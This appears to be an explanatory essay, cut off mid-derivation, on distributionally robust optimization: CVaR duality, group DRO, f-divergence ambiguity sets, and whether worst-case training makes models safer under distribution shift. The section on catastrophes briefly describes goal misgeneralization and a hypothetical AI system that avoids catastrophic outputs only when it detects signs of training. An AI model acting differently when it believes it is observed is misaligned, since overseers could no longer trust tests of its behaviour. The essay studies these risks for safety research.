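# Does training against worst-case input distributions make models safer when deployment differs from training?

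## What worst-case training is and what "safer" means here

Worst-case training, or distributionally robust optimization (DRO), fits a machine-learning model to the least favourable data it might plausibly meet, instead of to its training data as a whole. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must choose how much stock to order while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Machine-learning researchers adopted DRO because models in use often meet data unlike the data they trained on, and sometimes fail badly when they do.

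On a chest X-ray, for example, a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is often faint, but the chest drain usually used to treat it is much easier to see. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier built on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain, and 0.77 for those without one. Four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the easy cases dominated the overall score.

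But patients with a drain have already been treated. The patients whose lives are at risk are those without one, and they would presumably make up most of the cases in an emergency department that used the classifier to flag new arrivals.

More recent models have the same weakness. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a classifier in the ordinary way on films in which three quarters of the collapsed lungs came with a drain. Its AUC was 0.995 on test films where drain and disease always went together, but 0.23, much worse than guessing, on films where they never did, because the classifier was in effect detecting drains. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight large pretrained image models on small collapsed lungs, at first training only a simple classifier on top of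 each. Two models caught more than 95% of the cases with a drain, but none of the eight beat guessing on cases without one. Even after the whole network was retrained, the best model caught only 72% of the cases without a drain. A drain is an example of a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment.

### Averages, and what happens to them when the data shift

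A loss is a number that measures how wrong a single prediction is. The simplest one for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the mean loss the error rate. (Training usually substitutes a smoother function such as cross-entropy, since an optimizer has little to work with when the loss only jumps between 0 and 1.) The expected loss of a model θ under a distribution *P* is its mean loss over cases drawn from *P*. Average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, picks the model with the lowest mean loss on the *N* training examples:

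$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Average-loss training counts every example equally, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Suppose model A misses 5% of collapsed lungs with drains and 40% of those without, while model B misses 15% of each. If 80% of cases have drains, A misses 12% overall and B misses 15%, so average-loss training prefers A. If only 20% have drains, the same model A misses 33% and B still misses 15%. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports a similar effect with real X-rays. The measured performance of CheXNet, a widely studied X-ray classifier, rose notably as the share of collapsed lungs with drains in the test set increased.

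Distribution shift means that the training data and the deployment data come from different distributions. Three kinds are relevant below.

In a subpopulation shift, deployment has the same groups as training but in different proportions, as in the example above, where films without drains go from one in five to four in five. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, write the training distribution as a weighted sum of group distributions, $\sum_k \pi_k P_k$, and let only the weights $\pi_k$ change.

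In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but pedestrians should still be labeled as pedestrians.

In a conditional shift (many papers say "concept shift"), the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a traffic-signal controller that reads the number of vehicles in each lane. Once traffic patterns change, the same reading can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes.

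These categories overlap more than the definitions suggest. If the groups combine a label with a feature, say "collapsed lung, no drain" and "healthy, drain", then a change in their proportions also changes how often a film with a drain shows a collapsed lung. That makes the subpopulation shift a conditional shift too, at least for a model that relies on the drain. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of methods for subpopulation shift, uses "subpopulation shift" more broadly, to include attributes with no training examples, a harder problem that Kim and colleagues' definition excludes.

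### The worst-case objective as a game

Worst-case training replaces the average with a maximum. The designer first chooses an ambiguity set $\mathcal{Q}$ (also called an uncertainty set), which is a collection of distributions that deployment might resemble. Training then looks for the model whose expected loss is lowest on the least favourable member of that set:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

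*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) treats worst-case training as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner chooses a model, then the adversary chooses the distribution in the set that gives that model the highest expected loss. That loss is the learner's score. Statisticians tend to call the adversary "nature" and the distribution it chooses "least favorable", the phrase used in *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020). The adversary is the inner maximization in the formula, so no actual opponent need exist.

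Take models A and B again, and let the set contain every mixture of the two groups. Against A, the adversary puts all its weight on the films without drains and gets a miss rate of 40%. Against B it can get no more than 15%, whatever it does, so the learner chooses B. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, point out why the adversary never needs a subtle mixture in this setting. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The worst mixture is therefore a single group, and the objective reduces to

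$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

where *g* runs over groups that somebody has labelled in advance. This version goes by the name group DRO.

An algorithm can play the game in rounds. In the formulation of *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025), one player adjusts the model to lower a weighted sum of the group losses, and the other adjusts the weights to raise it. This is much like ordinary training, except that the examples have unequal weights that keep changing. Weighting examples unequally so that the data represent a different distribution is called reweighting.

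The effect of worst-case training depends on which distributions are in the set. If the set contains only the training distribution, the objective is the same as in average-loss training. If it contains every distribution over some range of possible inputs, the adversary can put all the probability on the single worst input. This limiting case is an older method called robust optimization, which Kuhn and colleagues note can be too conservative for practical use. Most sets fall between these extremes. A common choice, used in the software library that *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes, is to include every distribution within a distance ε of the training data. The designer chooses ε and the distance measure, which determine whether the inputs, the labels given the inputs, or both can change.

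### Changing frequencies and changing inputs

The choice of distance also distinguishes two kinds of protection that are easy to confuse because both involve an "adversary" and are called "robust".

When an *f*-divergence, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the distance between distributions, the adversary can only reweight the training distribution. Hu and colleagues write the shift as a ratio $r(x,y) = q(x,y)/p(x,y)$, where *p* is the training density and *q* the shifted one. The ratio can't be negative, its average under *p* must equal 1, and a case with zero probability under *p* still has zero probability under *q*. The adversary can therefore make a rare kind of film common, but it can't add a kind that the training distribution never contained.

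The other family lets the adversary alter individual inputs. Its sets are built on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so they allow small changes to the data points themselves. This is the setting of adversarial examples, which are existing inputs perturbed slightly to mislead a model, such as an image with a few pixels altered to flip a diagnosis. A classifier could resist every such alteration and still miss most collapsed lungs without drains. The reverse is also possible, so a guarantee against one kind of failure does not cover the other.

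### Three meanings of "safer"

A model can become safer in at least three senses, and an improvement in one of them need not bring the others along.

A model can be safer by spreading its errors more evenly across groups. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *ProME* (2026), a paper on training without group labels, argues for this measure because average accuracy hides failures on rare groups, and whether a deployed predictor is usable depends on its weakest group. Worst-group accuracy can be far below the average. Kim and colleagues simulated a task with four groups and gave it to TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables. When the two majority groups made up 90% of the training data, mean accuracy across the groups was about 66%, but worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

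A model can also be safer because it has fewer rare, severe failures. Group accuracy measures this poorly. The 0-or-1 loss gives a missed diagnosis the same weight whether or not the lung has been treated, although missing an untreated lung is much more dangerous. A classifier could also be equally accurate on every labelled group but fail disastrously on the one X-ray in a hundred thousand that fits none of the labels. Tail measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases, are better if the loss reflects the actual harm.

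The remaining sense of "safer" concerns what a capable system does in a situation it has not met before. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so heading for the corner earns almost as much reward as heading for the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse may still run competently to the empty corner.

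This is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines it as a failure in which a system keeps the capabilities it would need for the intended goal, but its behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes this from incompetence, such as an agent running into walls in an unfamiliar maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, citing Paul Christiano, call incompetent failures benign and competent ones malign. The labels are a little misleading, since an incompetent medical classifier can kill people. Still, a system that applies its full abilities to the wrong goal is a different problem, and possibly a worse one as abilities grow.

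Most experiments measure only how evenly errors are spread. Yang and colleagues observed in 2023 that work on subpopulation shift mainly reported worst-group accuracy and treated it as the gold standard. A rise in worst-group accuracy is good evidence that errors have become more even. Treating it as evidence about catastrophes or misdirected goals requires a further argument, which papers do not always supply.

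### Where the disagreement lies

Defenders of worst-case training argue that it makes models safer because a model with low expected loss on every distribution in the training set of distributions must also have low expected loss in deployment, if the deployment distribution is in that set. Sceptics, including Hu and colleagues, argue that it changes little because, in classification, the worst-case objective tends to produce the same model as average-loss training. Others think the question has no general answer because it depends on which distributions the designer put in the set.

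Part of this dispute is mathematical, but experiments can address much of it. Does worst-case training help when deployment only mixes known groups in new proportions, and does any of the benefit remain in conditions that never appeared in training? Should the adversary maximize loss, or regret, meaning the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss any available model could reach on the same distribution? How much does the protection reduce average performance, and do underrepresented users get worse results because of it? Language models raise a further difficulty, because their most harmful outputs may not belong to any group that anyone has labeled.

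## Why averaging the worst losses equals guarding against reweighted data

When the ambiguity set consists of reweightings of the data, preparing for a shifted deployment distribution and improving performance on the hardest training cases are the same objective. The simplest example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases.

### Ten losses and a capped adversary

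Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on eight examples, 1.0 on a ninth and 3.0 on a tenth. The mean is 0.48. With α = 0.2, the CVaR is the mean of the worst two losses, which is 2.0.

We can also compute the worst case over reweightings. An ordinary mean over *m* examples gives each one a weight of 1/*m*. The adversary can choose any other weights $q_i$ that are nonnegative, sum to 1, and are each at most 1/(α*m*). Here the ordinary weight is 0.1 and the cap is 0.5. To maximize the weighted loss, the adversary puts 0.5 on the loss of 3.0 and 0.5 on the loss of 1.0, which uses all the weight. The result is 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.0, the same as before.

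This is no accident of the numbers. A cap of 1/(α*m*) means that α*m* fully loaded examples use up all the weight, so the adversary always ends up averaging the worst fraction α. (If α*m* isn't a whole number, the next-worst example gets the remainder. With α = 0.25 the weights on the three worst examples would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.)

We can also read the cap as a minimum group size. If no case is more than 1/α times as common under *Q* as under the training distribution *P*, then α*Q* never exceeds *P*, so *P* is a mixture of *Q*, with weight α, and some other distribution. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) therefore describes CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size α. Nobody has to identify the high-loss group in advance, but α must be no larger than that group's share of *P*.

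### The threshold formula

A third way to get the same number needs neither sorting nor an adversary:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\lambda}\left\{\lambda+\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max(\ell_i-\lambda,\,0)\right\}$$

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) introduced this approach for investment portfolios. The sum includes only the part of each loss above the threshold λ.

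To see why it works, take any permitted weights and any λ. Because the weights sum to 1,

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\lambda+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\lambda)\ \le\ \lambda+\sum_i q_i\max(\ell_i-\lambda,0)\ \le\ \lambda+\frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\lambda,0)$$

The first inequality replaces negative terms with zero, and the second raises every weight to the cap. The right-hand side is therefore at least as large as the left for any choice of weights and λ, so the lowest value on the right is at least the highest value on the left. Optimization theorists call this weak duality.

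The two are equal (strong duality) when some choice of weights and λ turns both inequalities into equalities. The first is an equality if examples with losses below λ have no weight, and the second if examples with losses above λ have the maximum allowed weight. The adversary's best weights meet both conditions when λ is the loss at the boundary between the worst fraction α of examples and the rest.

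With the ten losses, 1/(α*m*) is 0.5, and the formula gives:

| λ | Sum of the excesses over λ | λ + 0.5 × sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The answer is too high at λ = 0 because the eight easy examples also count at five times their ordinary weight. It is also too high at λ = 2 because the threshold is above the loss of 1.0, which belongs in the tail. The formula gives the same value for any λ between 0.1 and 1.0. Raising λ by 0.1 within that range adds 0.1 to the first term and takes 0.1 off each of two excesses, which each count half, so the changes cancel.

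Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that the minimizing thresholds always form such an interval, which may be a single point. Its left end is the value at risk, the lowest level that the loss does not exceed with probability 1 − α. In the example it is 0.1, and it would still be 0.1 if the worst loss were 3,000 instead of 3. Their proof assumes a continuous distribution of losses, which a finite training set never has. The later paper *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers the discrete case.

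This makes training simpler because the learner minimizes over the model's parameters and λ together, instead of solving a min-max problem over models and distributions. If the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is for many linear models, the joint problem is also convex, so every local minimum is global.

### Other limits on the adversary

CVaR limits each weight separately, whereas an *f*-divergence limits the reweighting as a whole. The adversary multiplies the frequency of each case by some factor *r*, and the designer picks a convex function *f* with *f*(1) = 0. The divergence is the average $\mathbb{E}_P[f(r)]$, so cases whose frequency is unchanged add nothing to it. The ambiguity set contains every reweighting whose divergence is at most ρ, the radius of the set.

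The argument for CVaR carries over almost unchanged. The factors must average to 1 and their cost must not exceed ρ. For any λ and any ν ≥ 0, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[r\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_P[r\ell]+\lambda\left(1-\mathbb{E}_P[r]\right)+\nu\left(\rho-\mathbb{E}_P[f(r)]\right)=\lambda+\nu\rho+\mathbb{E}_P\left[r(\ell-\lambda)-\nu f(r)\right]$$

because the first added term is zero and the second can't be negative. The constraints have now become prices. The adversary pays λ for each unit of weight and ν for each unit of divergence, and can choose *r* for each case separately. The most that a case can contribute is $\nu f^*((\ell-\lambda)/\nu)$, where $f^*(s)=\max_t\{st-f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of *f*. Minimizing over the two prices gives the general formula:

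$$\max_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\nu\ge0,\ \lambda}\left\{\lambda+\nu\rho+\mathbb{E}_P\left[\nu f^*\left(\frac{\ell-\lambda}{\nu}\right)\right]\right\}$$

The derivation shows only that the left side can't exceed the right. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the two sides are equal if the radius is positive, *f* is continuous at 1, the worst-case expected loss is finite, and no distribution in the set has an expected loss of minus infinity. The last two conditions always hold when the losses are finite and the training set is finite.

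CVaR is the special case where *f* is 0 up to *r* = 1/α and infinite above that. Its conjugate is max(*s*, 0)/α, and substituting it into the general formula recovers the threshold formula.

Much of the theory uses the Cressie-Read family of divergences, which has one adjustable exponent *k*:

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)}$$

For *k* > 1, Duchi and Namkoong eliminate ν and get a formula very like the one for CVaR:

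$$\max_{Q:\,D_{f_k}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda}\left\{\lambda+c_k(\rho)\left(\mathbb{E}_P\left[\max(\ell-\lambda,0)^{k_*}\right]\right)^{1/k_*}\right\}$$

where $k_*=k/(k-1)$ and $c_k(\rho)=(1+k(k-1)\rho)^{1/k}$. Only losses above the threshold count here too, but now each excess is raised to the power $k_*$. With *k* = 4 that power is 4/3, with *k* = 2 it is 2, and with *k* = 1.5 it is 3. A smaller *k* makes large multiples of a case's frequency cheaper, so the set grows and the most extreme losses matter more. As *k* becomes large, $k_*$ approaches 1, and the formula turns into CVaR if the designer adjusts the radius so that $c_k$ tends to 1/α.

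At *k* = 1 the family gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A power can no longer express the penalty, and an exponential takes its place. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, state the formula for an adversary who can also move the data points. Without the movement it is

$$\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\nu>0}\left\{\nu\rho+\nu\log\mathbb{E}_P\left[e^{\ell/\nu}\right]\right\}$$

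and the worst-case weight of each example is proportional to $e^{\ell/\nu}$.

The ten losses show how much the choice matters. Give each divergence the smallest radius that still permits the weights the CVaR adversary chose, half on each of the two worst examples. That radius is 2 for *k* = 2 and log 5, about 1.61, for KL. The worst cases are then:

| Limit on the adversary | Weight on the loss of 3.0 | Weight on the loss of 1.0 | Weight on the other eight | Worst-case loss |
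|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each weight (CVaR, α = 0.2) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.00 |
| Chi-square divergence (*k* = 2) | 67.1% | 21.8% | 11.1% | 2.24 |
| KL divergence (*k* = 1) | 85.9% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 2.63 |

The KL adversary uses most of its budget on a single example. That may be what a designer wants if the example is a real, dangerous case, but it is a bad idea if the example is mislabelled.

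Heavy tails make the difference larger. Duchi and Namkoong point out that a divergence with *k* above 1 needs the loss to have a finite moment of order $k_*$, while the KL worst case is finite only if the average of $e^{\ell/\nu}$ is finite for some ν. If the chance of a large loss falls only as a power of its size, that average is infinite for every ν, so the KL worst case is infinite at any positive radius. The KL worst case computed on a finite training sample would not reveal this, because it is always finite.

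### Coherent risk measures

Financial mathematicians reached the same place from another direction. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". In terms of losses, the properties are:

- A position that never loses less than another is at least as risky.
- Adding a certain loss of *c* raises the risk by *c*.
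- Doubling a position doubles its risk, and likewise for other multiples.
- The risk of two positions held together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Value at risk fails the last one. Take two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. At the 95% level, each has a value at risk of 0, because it loses nothing 96% of the time. But the chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so the pair has a value at risk of 100. Splitting money between two loans therefore appears to create risk. By contrast, CVaR with α = 0.05 is 80 for each loan and about 103 for the pair, well under the sum of 160.

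*Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* describes a coherent risk measure as the maximum expected loss under several probability measures, so every coherent measure is the inner maximization of a worst-case training problem for some ambiguity set. The converse also holds, because an expected loss under any fixed distribution has all four coherence properties, and taking the maximum over a set of distributions preserves them.

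So a designer who picks an ambiguity set also picks an attitude to risk, perhaps without realizing it. For *f*-divergence sets, that attitude is built from CVaR. Duchi and Namkoong use the Kusuoka representation to write the worst-case expected loss over each set as the largest of a family of weighted averages of CVaR at different levels α. One such average might put some weight on the worst 1% of losses and some on the worst 20%.

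### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Group DRO also defines a coherent risk measure. Its adversary weights whole groups instead of single examples. A weighted average of group losses can't exceed the largest one, so the adversary can do no better than to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

CVaR has the same geometry as group mixtures. In both cases, the permitted weights form a flat-sided shape and the weighted loss is a linear function of the weights, so the loss always reaches its maximum at a corner. For group mixtures, each corner puts all the weight on one group. For CVaR on ten examples with α = 0.2, each of the 45 corners splits the weight equally between two examples.

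The worst-case loss depends heavily on which corners are available. The ten examples could be split into two groups of five, one with the loss of 3.0 and four losses of 0.1, and the other with the loss of 1.0 and four losses of 0.1. The group means would be 0.68 and 0.28, so the group DRO loss would be 0.68, compared with a CVaR of 2.0. The group adversary can't raise the weight of the loss of 3.0 without also raising the weight of the four easy examples in its group. This is an advantage if the labels mark the groups whose proportions will change, because training doesn't have to guard against reweightings that won't happen. If the labels don't mark those groups, the group objective may hide hard examples by averaging them with easy ones.

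*Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) compared weighting by class with weighting by individual image on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. All the models were trained on images altered to cause mistakes. With ordinary sampling, accuracy on altered test images was 51.4% on average and 23.5% for the worst class. When the sampler favoured classes with high losses, accuracy for the worst class rose to 32.0%, while the average fell to 50.1%. A sampler that favoured individual images with high losses left the worst class at 23.7%. A possible explanation from the paper's theory is that such a sampler needs more steps when it has more things to weight, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only ten classes.

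The single-group result holds for a fixed model. During training, the worst group can change from one step to the next, and at the solution several groups often have the same loss, because lowering one group's loss further would raise another's. The weights that balance those groups are then usually spread across them. This is why algorithms adjust the group weights gradually instead of putting all the weight on whichever group is currently worst.

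### What the equality guarantees

Write $R(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss of a model θ over the set $\mathcal{Q}$. The guarantee follows from the definition of a maximum:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta)]\le R(\theta)\quad\text{for every } Q\in\mathcal{Q}$$

If the ten examples were the whole population, the model's expected loss would be at most 2.0 in any deployment where no case became more than five times as common, regardless of which cases became more common or why. By duality, the designer can compute this bound from the training losses alone, and lowering the tail average is the same as lowering the bound.

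The guarantee covers only the reweightings in the set. If deployment consisted entirely of the case with loss 3.0, that case would be ten times as common as in training, and the expected loss would be 3.0. If deployment included a kind of case that no reweighting of the data can represent, the loss could be anything.

Even inside the set, the guarantee only puts an upper limit on the loss, without showing that the model does better than one trained on average loss. Suppose another model had a loss of 1.9 on all ten examples. Its CVaR is 1.9, so worst-case training would select it over the first model, whose CVaR is 2.0. But if deployment matches training, its expected loss is about four times the first model's (1.9 against 0.48). Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their method doesn't automatically beat average-loss training for shifts other than the worst one.

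A limit on the loss may also guarantee little about accuracy. With logarithmic loss, each wrong answer from a two-class classifier has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.69, so the error rate is at most the expected loss divided by 0.69. A limit of 2.0 on the expected loss therefore allows an error rate of 100%. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained linear classifiers on 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. Worst-case training cut the logarithmic loss of the worst subgroup by 17.5% to 27% but improved its accuracy only slightly.

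The most serious limitation for large neural networks comes from the finite training set. In practice, the adversary reweights the training examples rather than the population they came from. Suppose a network fits its training data so closely that its largest loss on any example is 0.001. The worst-case loss is a weighted average of those losses, so it is at most 0.001 for any choice of α or divergence. The network could still have a loss of 3.0 on a new X-ray, and the worst-case loss would not reflect this because no reweighting of the training set includes that X-ray.

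To draw conclusions about unseen cases, a designer also needs an argument that the tail of the training losses resembles the tail in the population. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) prove one such result in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, for losses between 0 and 1 and a finite collection of models. Their bound on the gap between the two tails shrinks as the training set grows, but increases with the number of models and in proportion to 1/α, so smaller tails need more data. For a network flexible enough to memorize its training set, such a bound will often be too loose to help.

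### Optimizing the tail in minibatches

The most direct algorithm computes the loss of every training example at each step, finds the adversary's best weights, and updates the model using the gradients with those weights. This is slow on a large dataset. Ordinary training can use minibatches, which are small random samples of the data, because their mean gradient is correct on average. But a minibatch generally gives a biased estimate of the worst-case gradient.

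The threshold formula is one way to avoid this problem, because for a fixed λ it is an ordinary average. But Curi and colleagues point out that near the solution only a fraction α of a random batch lies above the threshold. The other examples contribute no gradient, and the formula multiplies the remaining gradients by 1/α. With α = 0.01 and batches of 100, a typical update depends on about one example, whose gradient is multiplied by 100. Curi and colleagues therefore train the model alongside a sampler that gradually learns to draw the difficult examples more often.

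Levy and colleagues study a simpler method, which treats each batch as a small dataset and finds the adversary's best weights within it. For CVaR, that means averaging the worst fraction α of the batch. On average this understates the true objective, which is 2.0 for the ten losses with α kept at 0.2. Suppose we draw batches from those losses at random, with replacement. In a batch of one, the only possible weight is 1, so the average over many batches is 0.48, the ordinary mean, and worst-case training is the same as average-loss training. With batches of five, the method takes the largest loss in each batch, and the average is about 1.52 because many batches contain neither of the hard examples. The average rises to about 1.70 with batches of ten and 1.90 with batches of fifty.

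The error always goes in this direction because the threshold formula uses one λ for all the data in the full objective, while the batch method picks the best λ for each batch, which can never give a higher average. For CVaR, Levy and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, up to a constant, where *n* is the batch size. This bound depends on $\alpha n$, which is roughly the number of tail examples in a batch, rather than on the batch size alone.

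Levy and colleagues found that the bias in their experiments was usually much smaller than the worst-case theory allows. On the digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was small for nearly every batch size above 10. With a penalty on the chi-square divergence, training on ImageNet in batches of 5,000 came within 2% of the best training loss in about 17 minutes, compared with more than six hours using the full dataset. On the digits, training in batches of 10 never got that close. They also tested an estimator that randomly mixes batches of different sizes to approximate a very large batch with less computation. It removed most of the bias, but its gradients were so noisy that ordinary batches worked better.

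These models were linear classifiers on top of pretrained features. The analysis of the bias doesn't depend on that, but the proofs that training converges require a convex loss, and the loss is not convex for deep networks.

A small batch can also make different values of α equivalent. In a batch of 32, the cap lets the adversary put all the weight on the single worst example whenever α is 1/32 or less. Training with α = 0.01 is then identical to training with α = 0.001, although the first is supposed to protect subpopulations as small as one case in a hundred and the second as small as one in a thousand.

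## The case for worst-case training

The argument for worst-case training starts from the fact that a model with a low average loss can still have a high loss on rare cases. If the average loss is 0.01, the loss on one case in a thousand could be 10, because that case would add only 0.01 to the average. More generally, an average loss of ε allows a loss of up to ε/α on a group with share α, so the bound is weakest for small groups. A low CVaR at level α rules out a high average loss on any group with a share of at least α.

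Average-loss training can also create rare failures, because it can accept losses for a small group in exchange for gains for a large one. Suppose a system must choose one number for everybody, and each user's loss is the squared distance between that number and the one they want. Nine users in ten want 0 and the tenth wants 10. Average-loss training gives 1, so the majority has a loss of 1 and the minority has a loss of 81. Minimizing the worst group's loss gives 5, so everyone has a loss of 25.

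Duchi and Namkoong prove a general version of this. If each group's data are normally distributed around the group's own value, CVaR training approaches the choice that minimizes the largest group loss as α goes to zero, even though it doesn't use group labels. In the example, the average loss rises from 9 to 25. That increase isn't worth accepting if the losses measure mild annoyance, but it may be if a loss of 81 is a missed tumour. Duchi and Namkoong recommend the method for uses where errors can be serious, such as medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles, criminal justice and credit.

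### When one failure is too many

Some failures are so bad that no number of successes makes up for them. In his 2016 essay *Learning with catastrophes*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event we would not accept even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

Christiano's later essay *low stakes alignment* works out when average performance is good enough. Let ρ be the most that a single bad decision can cost, *k* the delay (in decisions) before the system can retrain on new data, and *T* the total number of decisions. He argues that a system with a good objective, retrained continually, should fall short of an ideal one by a total of no more than about ρ*k*√*T*. (The proof needs a convex loss, but he expects neural networks to behave similarly.)

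With *k* = 1 and a million decisions, the limit equals the loss from about a thousand worst-case decisions. If the worst decision causes a loss of a millionth of everything at stake, the total shortfall is at most about 0.1%, and retraining can repair the damage from a shift in the data. If one decision can cause the loss of everything at stake, the limit is about a thousand times the most that can be lost, so it guarantees nothing.

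Testing on random inputs can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an assistant gives a catastrophic answer to one request in ten million. A test on a million random requests has about a 90% chance of finding no problem, but a billion real requests would lead to about a hundred catastrophic answers. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. If such proposals are rare enough, even billions of samples may not contain one. A sufficiently capable system might also avoid them whenever it detects signs that it is in training.

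This is a strong argument for caring about the worst case, but a weaker one for reweighting the training data, because reweighting can't add catastrophes that the data don't contain. Christiano's adversary can go beyond the existing data. It plays the part of the environment and tries to construct situations in which the system does something that a separate overseer judges catastrophic. Each success goes into the training data with a reward of −1, and the system starts real work only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

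Searching every possible situation would take exponential time, so a practical adversary will miss some. Christiano thinks the approach has serious problems and can't work on its own. The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the structure of the network, without finding an input that causes one. Its methods had not outperformed simpler sampling methods in the experiments it describes.

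### Protecting groups that nobody has labelled

The argument for reweighting is stronger when the cases at risk are in the data but the designer doesn't know which they are. Group DRO, the version that Sagawa and colleagues studied, needs a group label for every training example. Many online services never ask users for their race or first language, and a designer may not know in advance which differences will matter.

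*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) showed that a lower limit on the size of the hidden group is enough to bound its loss. Let the population *P* be a mixture of unknown groups, and let *r* be the factor by which the adversary changes the frequency of each case. The paper's ambiguity set is a chi-square ball, which contains every reweighting for which $\mathbb{E}_P[(r-1)^2]$ is at most some radius. Proposition 2 states that with a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as large as the loss of any group with share α. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the group's loss.

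The proof starts from the same cap as CVaR. A case can be at most 1/α times as common in a group of share α as in the population, so *r*, its frequency in the group divided by its frequency in the population, lies between 0 and 1/α. If α is at most one half, *r* differs from 1 by at most 1/α − 1, so the average of $(r-1)^2$ is at most $(1/\alpha-1)^2$. The group's distribution is therefore in the ball, and the worst distribution in the ball is at least as bad.

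For a hidden minority of 10%, this radius is 81, far more than necessary. The proof allows for every case being ten times as common, but *r* has to average 1. Using that constraint gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[(r-1)^2]=\mathbb{E}_P[r^2]-1\ \le\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[r]-1=\frac{1}{\alpha}-1$$

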